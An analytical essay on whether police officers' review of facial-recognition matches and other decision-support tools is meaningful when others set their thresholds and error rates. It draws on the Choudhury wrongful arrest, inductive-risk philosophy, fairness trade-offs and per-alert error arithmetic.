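# Whether human review of police and public-sector algorithms is meaningful when others have set their values and error rates

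## The argument against relying on the officer's review

Police forces and other public agencies use software to help decide whom to arrest, where to send patrols, which families to visit and which travellers to question. Most of these programs are decision-support tools, which give an official a score, an alert or a ranking and leave the formal decision to that official. The agencies defend them largely on the ground that a person checks the output before anyone acts on it, so the person makes the decision. This check is usually called human review or having a "human in the loop". Critics answer that somebody else has already settled how the tool trades one kind of error against another, and that the person checking may never see how uncertain the output is. Both positions came up in a dispute over an arrest in southern England in January 2026.

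### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

Police handcuffed Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, while he was working at his parents' home in Southampton. They suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away, where he says he had never been. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that Thames Valley Police had matched him to footage of the burglar using retrospective facial recognition, which searches a stored image against a database after an event. Choudhury offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime, but the officers still took him into custody. They released him at 2am, after nearly ten hours.

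Accounts differ on small points. White's BBC report, *Mistaken arrest victim says police were laughing*, gives the date as 7 January and the distance as 80 miles. *Automated facial recognition software*, by Doughty Street Chambers, the barristers' chambers handling the arrested man's damages claim, gives the date as 8 January.

The force's explanation had two parts that are hard to reconcile. In a letter to Choudhury, which the magazine Prospect describes, Thames Valley Police accepted that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology" and called this a wider issue. The same letter ruled out racial profiling because officers had compared the images themselves before the arrest. The force also relied on that comparison in its public statement, telling White that the technology had supplied intelligence but "did not determine the arrest", which rested on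 the investigating officers' own visual assessment. The force apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. Wilding and Booth report that an officer also told Choudhury that he saw no need to raise the case for wider learning, since a strategic review of facial recognition was already under way.

This reasoning assumes that the officers' comparison of the two pictures separated the arrest from any fault in the software. But if bias in the software may have led to the arrest, the comparison did not separate them. It was also a weak independent test. The software had searched some 19 million photographs for faces like the burglar's, so anyone it put forward was likely to resemble him somewhat, and the officers then asked whether Choudhury resembled him.

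*How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, by Choudhury's solicitor, Gould (2026), lists other evidence the police had: the distance, the lack of any conviction, a photograph more than four years older than the crime, and obvious differences between the two faces. Gould is arguing one side of a lawsuit, and distance alone rules nobody out. Still, each item was a reason to telephone before sending anyone to the door. Choudhury says the officers who came to interview him told him they already knew from the footage and his picture that he was not the man. If so, human review did catch the error, but about ten hours late.

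### From data to action

A decision-support tool uses software to turn data, such as photographs, crime reports or case files, into a score. If the score reaches or exceeds a threshold that somebody has set, the tool reports a match, an alert or a high risk. These results go to an official, who decides what to do about them. Predictive policing uses past data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit or suffer it. Its output is a map or a list of names instead of a face, but the order of steps is much the same.

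Each step of a retrospective face search in Britain can be traced to the people responsible for it. The data are custody photographs, and police forces decide which to keep. Choudhury's was there because officers had arrested him in Portsmouth in 2021, after what he describes as an attack on him during a night out. They released him without charge. Prospect recounts that a judge had ruled in 2012 that police were unlawfully keeping photographs of people released without charge. In 2026, inspectors were still finding photographs in the searchable set that forces should have deleted, according to *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a press release from HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales.

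The scoring software comes from the German company Cognitec, and the Home Office, the interior ministry, bought it for all police forces. It reduces each face to biometric data and computes a similarity score, which measures how closely the data from two images match. A higher score means the images are more likely to show the same person, but the score is not the probability that they do.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the software describes how a trained operator then looks through the returned images and passes any confirmed match to an investigating officer, who reviews it again alongside the other evidence. Both must look for corroboration, meaning evidence that connects the person to the offence and does not come from the tool. The summary stresses that the algorithm makes no decisions. Choudhury's case involved a further step, because officers from the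 neighbouring Hampshire force made the arrest at the request of Thames Valley Police. These front-line officers were the furthest removed from the search.

Live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist, leaves far less time between the alert and the decision to stop someone. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, an official log, records that over three days at the port of Holyhead one camera captured 2,038 faces, which were compared with a watchlist of 1,942 at a threshold of 0.64, and that there were no alerts. An officer standing by the camera would have had no part in computing the scores, and the threshold would have meant little to anyone who did not know how often the software errs at that setting.

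"Designers" here means everyone who fixes a tool's settings before the front-line officer sees an output, including vendors, ministries, national police bodies and the managers of individual forces. Engineers are only some of them, and often not the most important. Facial recognition vendors supply default settings, but the organisation using the system can change them. Police chiefs, for example, have both raised and lowered the threshold for the national database, at one stage lowering it after forces lobbied for a setting that would give them more possible matches. Prospect reports that the forces knew of the bias at that setting and argued that it posed little risk because human operators would make the final decision. The forces thus used the promise of human review as a reason to accept more errors from the tool.

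### Kotsoglou and Oswald's objection

Kotsoglou and Oswald, two legal scholars at Northumbria University, had identified the difficulty six years earlier in *The long arm of the algorithm* (2020). They began with the High Court's 2019 judgment in the Bridges case on live facial recognition in South Wales, in which the judges treated the officer's own review of a match as an important safeguard.

Kotsoglou and Oswald doubted that a computer match can supply the reasonable suspicion that English law requires before police stop and search someone or make an arrest. The official code on stop and search requires suspicion to have an objective basis in facts, information or intelligence. A match is probabilistic, so it does not by itself single out one individual. Manufacturers can set the default rate of false alarms "at will", and the end user can then move the threshold to any value. A force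 that most fears missing a wanted person will choose a setting that avoids false negatives, where the tool misses someone it should flag, and will get more false positives, where it flags someone it should not. The error rate therefore partly reflects the force's priorities, and an officer who treats the match as an objective fact adopts those priorities, perhaps unknowingly.

(One sentence in the paper pairs a threshold set too high with false positives and one set too low with false negatives. It should be the other way round: a high threshold lets less through, so the tool misses more people and wrongly flags fewer. The argument does not depend on it.)

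They then asked how much of a safeguard human review is when an officer on the ground receives a finding and a request to act on it, while decisions about the values in the tool, and so about its uncertainties, "are made elsewhere". They added that numerical scores tend to influence the people who read them, which could leave an officer with discretion on paper but not in practice. They also saw no guarantee that values chosen in an industrial setting would match the priorities of criminal justice, where an old principle associated with the jurist William Blackstone holds that convicting an innocent person is far worse than letting a guilty one go.

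The paper is short and reports no experiment. It raises the value of the human eye only as a question, and a reader could answer that the eye is worth quite a lot. The paper would also keep the officer's role. It holds that only a person with legal authority may decide to stop, arrest or convict, and that an algorithm can supply data for that decision but never make it. It calls for codes of practice that set out openly which trade-off between errors is acceptable in each setting, so that officers, judges and juries do not become "the long arm of the algorithm".

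### The premises

Spelled out, and widened from face matching to decision-support tools in general, the argument runs as follows.

1. The outputs of a decision-support tool embody value choices, chiefly about how many false positives to accept in order to avoid a false negative.
2. The outputs carry uncertainties that the officer is not shown.
3. People other than the officer made those choices.
4. Meaningful review, the kind that can detect and stop wrong or unjustified outcomes, requires some grasp of the choices and uncertainties or some power over them.
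5. In practice officers do not make up the deficit.

Therefore the officer's review cannot by itself justify using the tool.

Premises 1 and 3 are hard to dispute for facial recognition, given that police bodies have argued in writing over where to set the threshold. Premise 2 needs more care, because any officer could in principle read a published error rate. The Home Office released its test results in December 2025, a month before Choudhury's arrest. Wilding and Booth report that, at certain settings, the software produced false positives for 4.0% of Asian faces and 0.04% of white ones. But a figure in a technical report is much less likely to reach an investigator than a warning beside the match on their screen. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* describes a Home Office survey of 779 users of the national database, nearly two-thirds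 of whom could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which is false if taken strictly. An investigator who had never heard of a threshold could have rung Choudhury's employer, learned about the meetings and dropped him as a suspect. Officers also rely every day on instruments that other people calibrated. Few would call a roadside breath test improper because the constable cannot explain how the cut-off was set.

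A weaker form of the premise is easier to defend. The reviewer has to know enough about the output to recognise what it doesn't establish, and therefore what else to check. For a face match, the reviewer may need to know only one rule, which Gould quotes from the College of Policing's guidance: matches are "investigative leads only".

Premise 5 depends on whether officers in fact know and follow even that rule. About a third of officers in the Home Office survey either wrongly thought that a match counts legally as evidence of identification or were unsure. Only 13% of eligible users responded, so the true proportion could be higher or lower. The survey covered people who use the database themselves, and most existing training is aimed at them, so the investigators who receive the matches may well know less. The inspectors found that investigators did not always corroborate a match before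 acting on it.

The same inspection also offers some support for relying on the officer's review. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes its finding that experienced investigators generally understood the technology's limits and the need to corroborate, while less experienced ones often had a weaker understanding. Inspectors found only a few cases in which officers relied too heavily on a match and acted inappropriately. Biometric Update notes that inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the software's bias had led to any wrongful arrest. Thames Valley Police, however, had conceded that possibility to Choudhury.

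So premise 5 is true of some officers some of the time. That is enough for the conclusion, because British agencies run more than 300,000 of these searches a year and the Home Office cites the visual check and the search for corroboration as protection in all of them. A safeguard that depends on an experienced investigator handling the case is not enough on its own to protect against errors in every search.

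The five premises do not support the much stronger claim that the officer's review is worthless. Reviewers who catch even a tenth of the false matches spare real people a night in a cell, and the officers who came to question Choudhury seem to have needed only a look at the pictures to see the mistake. The argument is a reason to keep the review and to ask the designers for a separate defence of the threshold, the error rates and the contents of the database. A tool might pass that test comfortably. The argument is consistent with HMICFRS's view that retrospective facial recognition is a valuable and proportionate tool where police use it appropriately.

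## How a threshold decides which errors are acceptable

The argument's first premise is that a tool's threshold embodies a value choice. The idea behind this premise is older than computerised policing. In the 1950s, philosophers of science disagreed about whether a scientist can accept a hypothesis without making a moral judgment.

### How sure is sure enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot accept or reject hypotheses without making value judgments. No amount of evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on what happens if they are wrong. Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. A tester could reasonably pass the buckles on evidence that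 would be too weak for the drug. Rudner also wondered how certain the Manhattan Project physicists had needed to be, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later named this problem inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. Douglas (2000) revived the idea in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, using examples from toxicology. She pointed out that, for any one test, changing the standard of proof reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Only a better test reduces both, and better tests are expensive. A two-year cancer study on just 200 rats cost about $3 million.

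Douglas argued that values can affect how much evidence to demand but are not themselves evidence. A detective who dreads missing a burglar has no better reason than anyone else to believe that a particular man did it, but she does have a reason to investigate him on weaker evidence.

### The decision rule

Rudner gave no formula, but one follows from a rule that his critic Richard Jeffrey set out three years later in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). Jeffrey described a skater who is 80% confident that the ice on a lake will hold. The skater should multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each action and take the action with the higher total. If a soaking is as bad as an afternoon's skating is good, he should skate. He should stay on the shore only if the soaking is more than four times as bad as the skating is good.

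The same reasoning applies to a police stop. Let p be the probability that the person in front of an officer is the suspect. C_FP measures how much worse it is to stop the wrong person (a false positive) than to let that person walk past, and C_FN measures how much worse it is to let the suspect walk past (a false negative) than to stop them. A correct decision therefore counts as zero.

Stopping the person is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Letting the person go is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Stopping is the better choice when

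(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed suspect is four times as bad as a wrongful stop, the officer should stop a person when the probability that they are a suspect is above 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.20. Among 100 people who each have a 20% chance of being a suspect, stopping everyone leads to about 80 wrongful stops, or 80 units of harm. Stopping no one leads to about 20 missed suspects at four units each, which is also 80. At any higher probability, stopping everyone does less harm than stopping no one.

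If a wrongful result is ten times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 10 / 11, or about 0.91. This uses Blackstone's ratio of ten guilty people to one innocent. But Blackstone was writing about criminal punishment, and a mistaken two-minute stop does much less harm than a mistaken conviction. A legal system can therefore let police stop people at 0.20 and still refuse to convict anyone at 0.91. Readers who disagree with a factor of four or ten can substitute their own, and they don't need to value a wrongful stop in pounds because only the ratio matters.

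### Reading the costs off a threshold

The formula also works backwards. If an agency acts whenever the probability exceeds some threshold t, the choice makes sense only if

C_FN / C_FP = (1 − t) / t.

A threshold of 0.50 treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. At 0.05, a miss counts 19 times as much as a false alarm, and at 0.80 it counts a quarter as much. The threshold sets these weights even if no one at the agency discussed them.

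A threshold distributes errors even if nobody examined the values it implies. A force may have kept the vendor's default, or picked the setting that produced as many alerts as its officers could handle. The implied ratio is what someone would have to believe for the threshold to be right, and it doesn't show what anyone did believe. One can therefore object that values nobody held are not values at all. Rudner noticed the same thing in statistics, where he quoted a textbook's admission that there was "nothing sacred" about the customary levels of significance. Magnus (2022), in *The scope of inductive risk*, considers unthinking conventions, sealed instruments and opaque algorithms, and concludes that the values in such cases may belong to institutions or to people in the past. That seems right for a default that a force inherits from a supplier.

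Reading the formula backwards works only if t is a probability. Holyhead's setting of 0.64 was a similarity score, so putting it into the formula would give a meaningless answer. To find the implied cost ratio, one would need to know how often a person who scores about 0.64 really is the person on the watchlist. That depends on the software, the lighting and how many wanted people walk past. The same score points to a lower probability where fewer wanted people pass, so a force that moves its camera to such a place without changing the setting has become more willing to stop innocent people.

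Choosing the most accurate threshold still involves a judgement about which errors are acceptable, because minimising the total number of errors counts every error equally. It can also produce absurd results when the predicted event is rare. Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2020), in *Algorithms and values in justice and security*, repeat data scientist Colleen McCue's example of a program that predicts whether a robbery will escalate into an assault and always answers no. The program could be right 95% of the time, but it would be useless because it would miss every robbery that did escalate.

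### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey agreed that decisions need values but denied that scientists should supply them. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A physician is deciding whether to give it to a child, and a vet whether to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child. If so, a scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will give one of them bad advice. Applying the stricter standard to both doesn't help, because the vet then throws away vaccine good enough for monkeys. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report the probability that the batch is clean and leave the physician and the vet to weigh the consequences themselves.

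This is the best reply to the first premise, and it applies readily to policing. A possible face match can lead to a phone call, a visit or an arrest. If a false lead would only mean a call to someone's employer, a 5% chance that the person is the burglar might be enough, but it would not justify a night in a cell. A single threshold cannot suit both responses, so Jeffrey would probably have disliked the ordinary match alert as much as Kotsoglou and Oswald do. But he would have proposed a simple fix in which the tool reports a probability and the officer chooses the response. If that worked, embedded values would be a fault of badly designed tools, not of decision-support tools in general.

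Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, and that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgments. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that kind of hypothesis either, though he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. Jeffrey seems to have the stronger logical argument, since a person can be 80% confident of something without first adopting a theory about her own confidence. But before a program can print 0.80, somebody has to decide that the test data were good enough and that the model was fit to release, and those decisions are acceptances in Rudner's sense.

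Douglas replies with an example. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats dosed with dioxin. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver three times, the last in 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven experts who looked in 1990 could not agree, so they decided by majority vote, and their count led the state of Maine to relax its rules. A pathologist who classes the borderline slides as harmless risks leaving the public exposed, while one who classes them as cancerous risks burdening industry needlessly. A regulator who sees only the final estimate of risk cannot tell how the borderline slides were classed, and so cannot correct for it.

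Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument as he stated it, and rebuilds it for scientists who advise governments. She starts from the fact that an adviser's evidence is usually messier than the scale on which she must report it. If the scale offers only low, medium and high, an adviser whose view lies between two of them has to round up or down, and who suffers depends on which she chooses. Risk tools that sort people into three colours have the same problem.

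Gregor Betz, another philosopher of science, has defended value-free reporting against this line of argument. He argues that scientists can hedge their claims until what is left is beyond reasonable doubt. They can give a range instead of a single figure, state their assumptions, or say only that an outcome is possible. In his view, asserting a claim like that takes no contested value judgment, because the chance of error is negligible.

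Betz has a good case when a committee writes a long report for readers with time to study it. When the reader is an officer, hedging makes the report freer of values mostly by leaving more of the judgment to the officer. Suppose a tool accurately showed its uncertainty by giving the chance of a true match as between 5% and 40%. With a threshold of 0.20, the decision rule gives no answer, and the officer has to choose which end of the range to believe.

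### Values inside the score

In machine learning, developers can also decide how much each kind of error matters before anyone sets a threshold. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, studied programs that sort cases into two classes, such as high-risk and low-risk borrowers. The program compares many candidate formulas on past cases with known outcomes and keeps the one with the smallest total loss. A loss function defines how much each kind of mistake adds to that total. Karaca argues that modellers have to make a social value judgment to set these weights, because the data don't determine them. The builders of Durham police's custody tool, for instance, deliberately gave different errors different weights.

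For example, if 20 of 100 similar people later offended, a program that counts all errors equally should learn to give such people a score of 0.20. If the modeller instead builds in the four-to-one ratio from the earlier example, by counting every missed offender four times in training, the 20 offenders weigh as much as the 80 people who did not offend, and the program learns a score of 0.50. An official who reads that score as an even chance of offending will be badly wrong, since only one in five of these people offended.

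Designers can correct this distortion by comparing the scores with actual outcomes and rescaling them so that 0.20 means one in five, which restores much of Jeffrey's division of labour. But some value judgments are harder to reverse, and Karaca's more general point still holds. Deciding how much inductive risk to build into a model is separate from deciding whether to use it, and the different people who make these decisions may not share the same priorities. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, similarly criticises the idea that values enter only through the data and the final decision, because it leaves out the design choices in between.

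These value judgments may make little difference in some police tools. One that shifts a probability from 0.90 to 0.89, for example, will rarely change what an officer does. Karaca notes that the philosopher Wendy Parker thought a parallel argument about climate models exaggerated the influence of social values on estimates of uncertainty. The value choices in a tool aren't necessarily bad, either. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that machine-learning systems are value-laden in ways similar to human decision-making, so an agency that scrapped its software and trusted its officers' instincts would still be making such choices.

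### Would raw scores return the choice to officers?

Even if a force took Jeffrey's advice and showed its officers the scores, it would still need a threshold to select which pairs they see. At Holyhead, comparing every face with the whole watchlist meant nearly four million pairs, more than anyone standing beside a camera could look through.

Front-line officers can be stricter than the designers who set the threshold, but not more lenient. An officer who sees an alert at 0.66 can decide that the match is too weak and let the person go, but officers never see a face that scored 0.62, below the threshold, so they cannot act on it. Their review can therefore reduce false positives but cannot recover misses.

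It isn't obvious that officers should set the threshold entirely by themselves. An officer who considers a missed shoplifter twenty times as bad as a wrongful stop would act on any probability above about 0.05, while a colleague who weighs the two equally would wait for 0.50. Whether police stopped a given shopper would then depend on who was on duty. Steele also relies on a difference between private and public decisions to complete Rudner's argument. Police powers are public, and the person harmed by a false positive is not the one deciding. That is a good reason for a public body to set and publish the ratio between the two harms.

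The officer can usefully keep the choice of how to respond, which is open at any threshold. Jeffrey's advice is sound here because an investigator who knows that a lead is weak can choose a response that does little harm if the lead is false.

### Choices that no slider can undo

So far this section has covered where to set the threshold on a scale. Designers also decide what the scale measures, and moving the threshold does not change that.

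Designers' value choices begin with what to predict. The Allegheny child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania, for example, has used a child's removal from home as a proxy for maltreatment. *Interventions over Predictions* (2017) goes further, arguing that the core ethical dispute over criminal risk assessment is about its purpose, and that debates over bias and accuracy miss this if they assume the aim is to predict an individual's future crimes. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast of who will reoffend doesn't identify what might prevent it.

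The choice of data matters as much as the threshold. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* contrasts two American systems for forecasting crime by place. PredPol used the type, time and location of past crimes, so its maps showed police where to go but not why crime happened there, and the natural response was to send a patrol. Risk Terrain Modeling adds physical features of places. If it linked car theft to poor street lighting, the city could fix the lights. A police chief who buys one system instead of the other partly decides what police are for, and changing the number of high-risk squares on the map will not reverse that decision.

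According to the same paper, these systems concentrate on street crime, such as theft and assault, and largely ignore white-collar crime. Managers then measure success by the street crime that the tool helps to prevent, which rewards a force for concentrating on offences that poor people disproportionately commit. It also matters when a force consults the tool. Managers can use a forecast at the start, to decide which neighbourhoods get more officers, or only afterwards, to direct officers within a neighbourhood they have already chosen. The early use is more likely, according to the paper, to bring extra police to minority communities that are already over-policed.

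In face searches, the equivalent choice is whose pictures to put in the database or on the watchlist. A higher threshold might have spared Choudhury, because a match would have required a closer resemblance, but it would not have determined whether his picture belonged in the database.

### Error rates that cannot all be equal

Designers also choose which groups' error rates to equalise. When the base rate (the share of people who have the property sought) differs between groups, no tool that makes mistakes can be equally good for every group in every respect. Designers then cannot avoid the choice.

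In an invented example, a tool predicts which people will commit an offence within a year. Groups A and B have 100 people each, and 50 people in group A will offend, compared with 20 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will offend | 50 | 20 |
| Will not offend | 50 | 80 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 16 |
| Wrong flags | 10 | 4 |
| Missed offenders | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
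| Share of offenders missed | 20% | 20% |
| Share of non-offenders with a wrong flag | 20% | 5% |

The tool has the same results for both groups on two of these measures. In each group, four out of five flags are correct, and the tool misses one offender in five. Among people who will never offend, though, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

A different tool might still miss one offender in five but wrongly flag 20% of non-offenders in both groups. In group B, that would mean 16 wrong flags alongside the 16 correct ones. Innocent people in both groups would face the same risk of being wrongly flagged, but a flag would be correct 80% of the time in group A and only 50% of the time in group B.

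Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, tied these quantities together for the tools that American courts use to predict reoffending. If b is the base rate, v the share of flags that are correct and m the share of offenders missed, then the share of non-offenders with a wrong flag must equal

b / (1 − b) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m).

If designers make v (the share of flagged people who are flagged correctly) and m (the share of true cases the tool misses) the same for both groups, each group's base rate determines its false positive rate. The false positive rates will then differ unless the base rates are equal or the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

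Designers therefore have to decide which inequality to accept. Keeping flags equally reliable lets the official read every flag the same way, but innocent people in the group with the higher base rate are wrongly flagged more often. Equalising the wrong flags gives innocent people in both groups the same risk, but the official then needs to know that a flag on someone in group B is weaker evidence. An officer can't tell from a single flag which option the designers chose. The base rates may also be unreliable. If the tool learned from arrests, and police had arrested people in group A more readily for the same behaviour, some of the difference between 50 and 20 would reflect past policing instead of offending.

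Skeem and Lowenkamp, in *Using Algorithms to Address Trade-Offs Inherent in Predicting Recidivism*, point out that prediction involves these trade-offs whether an algorithm or a person does it. Giving the whole job back to officers would keep the trade-off and make it harder to measure, because officers rarely record how likely they thought it was that the people they let pass were offenders.

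## What an error rate tells the officer who receives an alert

The argument's second premise is that officers are not shown the uncertainties in a tool's outputs. A force can respond by publishing an error rate, but that rate does not measure what an officer who has just received an alert needs to know, which is how likely it is that this person is on the watchlist. Published error rates for live facial recognition are very low. The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, a web page about a trial that ran from June to October 2026, reports nine incorrect alerts from 1,380,882 faces scanned, or 0.00065%.

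### Errors per face and errors per alert

The Australian percentage divides the false alerts by all the faces scanned. A commuter can use it to judge how often the cameras pick out the wrong person. But nearly all the people scanned set off no alert, so no officer had to decide anything about them. The trial produced 292 alerts, of which nine, or 3.1%, were wrong. That figure is closer to what an officer needs, because it covers only the cases that reach officers.

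The second percentage is an average across all alerts. A sharp image with a very high similarity score deserves more trust than a blurred one that barely reached the threshold, but both count equally in the average. The probability that any one alert is right may therefore be well above or below 96.9%.

British guidance uses the rate per face. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) defines the false alert rate as the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number who pass the camera. It suggests a rate of 0.1% or less in most situations.

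The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, does far better than that. Its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports ten false alerts among more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. POST, the office that briefs the UK Parliament on science and technology, puts total alerts at 2,077, so about one in 200 was wrong. In 2020, 87.5% of the force's alerts were false, according to the South West Londoner's account of its deployment records.

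Two smaller British operations had almost the same error rate per face. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025) reports one false alert in 383,356 match attempts. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, reports that a British Transport Police pilot had scanned over 330,000 faces by June 2026 and produced only one alert, which was false.

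| Force | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False alerts per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| Metropolitan Police | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Essex | 383,356 (match attempts) | 61 | 1 | 0.0003% | 1.6% |
| British Transport Police | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

One alert is far too few to judge the railway pilot by. The pilot will continue until November, according to Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026). The Australian figure also rests on small numbers. Eurasia Review's opinion article *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* cites an earlier count of eight wrong alerts out of 209, or 3.8%.

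Chance does not explain the whole spread, however. London had an alert for roughly every 1,450 faces and Western Australia one for every 4,700, which suggests that people on the watchlist passed the London cameras more often. Where such people are rarer, the same number of false alerts makes up a larger share of all alerts.

### A crowd of 50,000

Suppose 50,000 people walk past a camera, 20 of them are on the watchlist, and the system finds 80% of those, which is 16 people. If the false alert rate is 0.1%, the College of Policing's ceiling, about 50 other people also set off alerts. Officers receive about 66 alerts, and 16 of them, or about one in four, are correct.

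At the Metropolitan Police's reported rate, a crowd of this size would produce a false alert only about one time in six. Officers would still receive the same 16 correct alerts, so about 99% of alerts would be correct.

In general, let b be the base rate, here the share of passers-by on the watchlist. Let h be the share of those people whom the system finds, and f the share of everyone else who set off a false alert. The probability that an alert is right is

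b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × f).

In the example, b is 0.0004 and h is 0.8 in both cases, and changing f alone moves the answer from 24% to 99%. The alert may not show the officer which case applies, since in both the officer may see a camera image beside a watchlist photograph.

Under the decision rule derived from Jeffrey's work, acting on every alert in the first case is justified only if the officer thinks missing a suspect is at least three times as bad as a wrongful stop. In the second case, almost any view of the two harms would justify a brief conversation.

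Real software can produce both situations at different settings. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used footage of 401 volunteers who walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, most of them about ten times. Testers first ran the footage against a watchlist that included the volunteers, to see how often the software found them. They then took the volunteers off the watchlist and ran the footage against about 180,000 custody photographs, so every alert for a volunteer was false.

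The laboratory scaled the false alert rates down to a watchlist of 18,000, about the size that the Metropolitan Police uses. Applied to the crowd of 50,000, its results give these averages:

| Threshold | People found, out of 20 | False alerts | Chance that an alert is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 18.8 | 60 | 24% |
| 50 | 18.3 | 26 | 41% |
| 55 | 17.9 | 9 | 67% |
| 60 | 17.3 | 2.5 | 87% |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 loses one or two correct alerts and removes nearly all the false ones. The figures in the bottom rows are rough, because the test produced only seven false alerts at 55 and two at 60.

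### What a similarity score can add

Officers in Western Australia consider the similarity score when they assess an alert. The score helps only if they know how often past alerts with similar scores were correct. Each manufacturer uses its own scale, so a 55 from Corsight is not comparable to a 0.64 from NEC.

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists the same minimum score, 0.64, for every deployment. On 23 July at Oxford Circus, the cameras scanned about 50,465 faces and produced 12 alerts, none of which the force recorded as false. On 3 August in Cricklewood, they scanned about 3,500 and produced six, one of them false. Cricklewood's false-alert rate per face was about 90 times the force's annual average but well within the College's ceiling. One false alert is too little evidence to judge Cricklewood by, and most deployments had none, but an alert at 0.64 did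 not have a 64% chance of being right.

Test results can show how strongly a score supports a match. At a threshold of 55 and a watchlist of 18,000, the National Physical Laboratory's figures imply that someone on the watchlist is about 5,000 times as likely to set off an alert as someone who is not. Before an alert, the odds that a random member of the example crowd is on the list are about 1 to 2,500. The alert multiplies those odds by about 5,000, raising them to about 2 to 1, which is the 67% in the table. If only two people in the crowd were on the list, the same alert would be right about one time in six.

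Those odds are an average over all alerts at 55 or above, and alerts with low scores are much less likely to be correct. Between 55 and 60, the example crowd yields about six false alerts and, on average, half a correct one. An alert in that band would be right less than one time in ten, while one above 60 would be right almost nine times in ten. These are rough estimates because the test produced so few errors. Still, an officer who knew them would treat a 57 very differently from a 65, which isn't possible if the alert shows only "match".

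### From the test to the street

The volunteers walked on sunny days, and organisers had asked them not to look down at their phones. Their watchlist photographs were good and had been taken the same day. A police force may have only an old custody picture, and according to POST, crowds, poor images and partly covered faces all reduce accuracy. Even in the test, the share of volunteers the system found at a threshold of 55 ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus.

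A larger watchlist also produces more false alerts, because every extra photograph is another chance for a stranger to resemble someone. The laboratory expects ten times as many photographs to produce about ten times as many false alerts, as long as the rate stays low. At a threshold of 55, the example crowd would set off about 85 false alerts instead of nine if the watchlist held all 180,000 photographs.

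The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly runs large tests of facial recognition software, which vendors and police forces often cite. The College of Policing calls these tests a good starting point, but says that forces must work out how the results apply to their own system and will usually learn more by testing on realistic data. The Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) relied on NIST and National Physical Laboratory assessments of the NEC algorithm that London uses. Those assessments were reasonable evidence about the software, but they could not show how many people on a watchlist in Australia would walk past the cameras there.

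Results from the street are better evidence on false alerts, though they have gaps too. The Metropolitan Police's log has a separate column for true alerts that remain unconfirmed, which includes one of the 12 alerts at Oxford Circus. An ordinary deployment also can't show how many wanted people the cameras missed. To measure that, the College says, a force has to send known people past the cameras and count how often the system finds them.

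### Whose faces the errors fall on

An overall false alert rate can meet the guidance even when the rate for one group does not. At a threshold of 50 and with a watchlist of 18,000, the National Physical Laboratory found that Corsight's overall false alert rate was about 0.05%, half the College's ceiling. The rate for Black women was about 0.27%, with a wide margin of error, and White volunteers had no false alerts. The laboratory judged the software inequitable at this setting.

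This changes how likely an alert is to be right. In the example crowd, an alert at that setting would be right 41% of the time on average. If Black women were as likely as anyone else to be on the watchlist, an alert about a Black woman would be right only about 12% of the time.

At 55 the laboratory considered the software equitable because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. But three people accounted for all seven false alerts, which the laboratory says is too few to reveal a difference. The group averages imply that one Black woman set off five of the seven, on about half of her walks past the cameras. Someone who resembles a person on the watchlist may face a risk far above any published average every time she passes.

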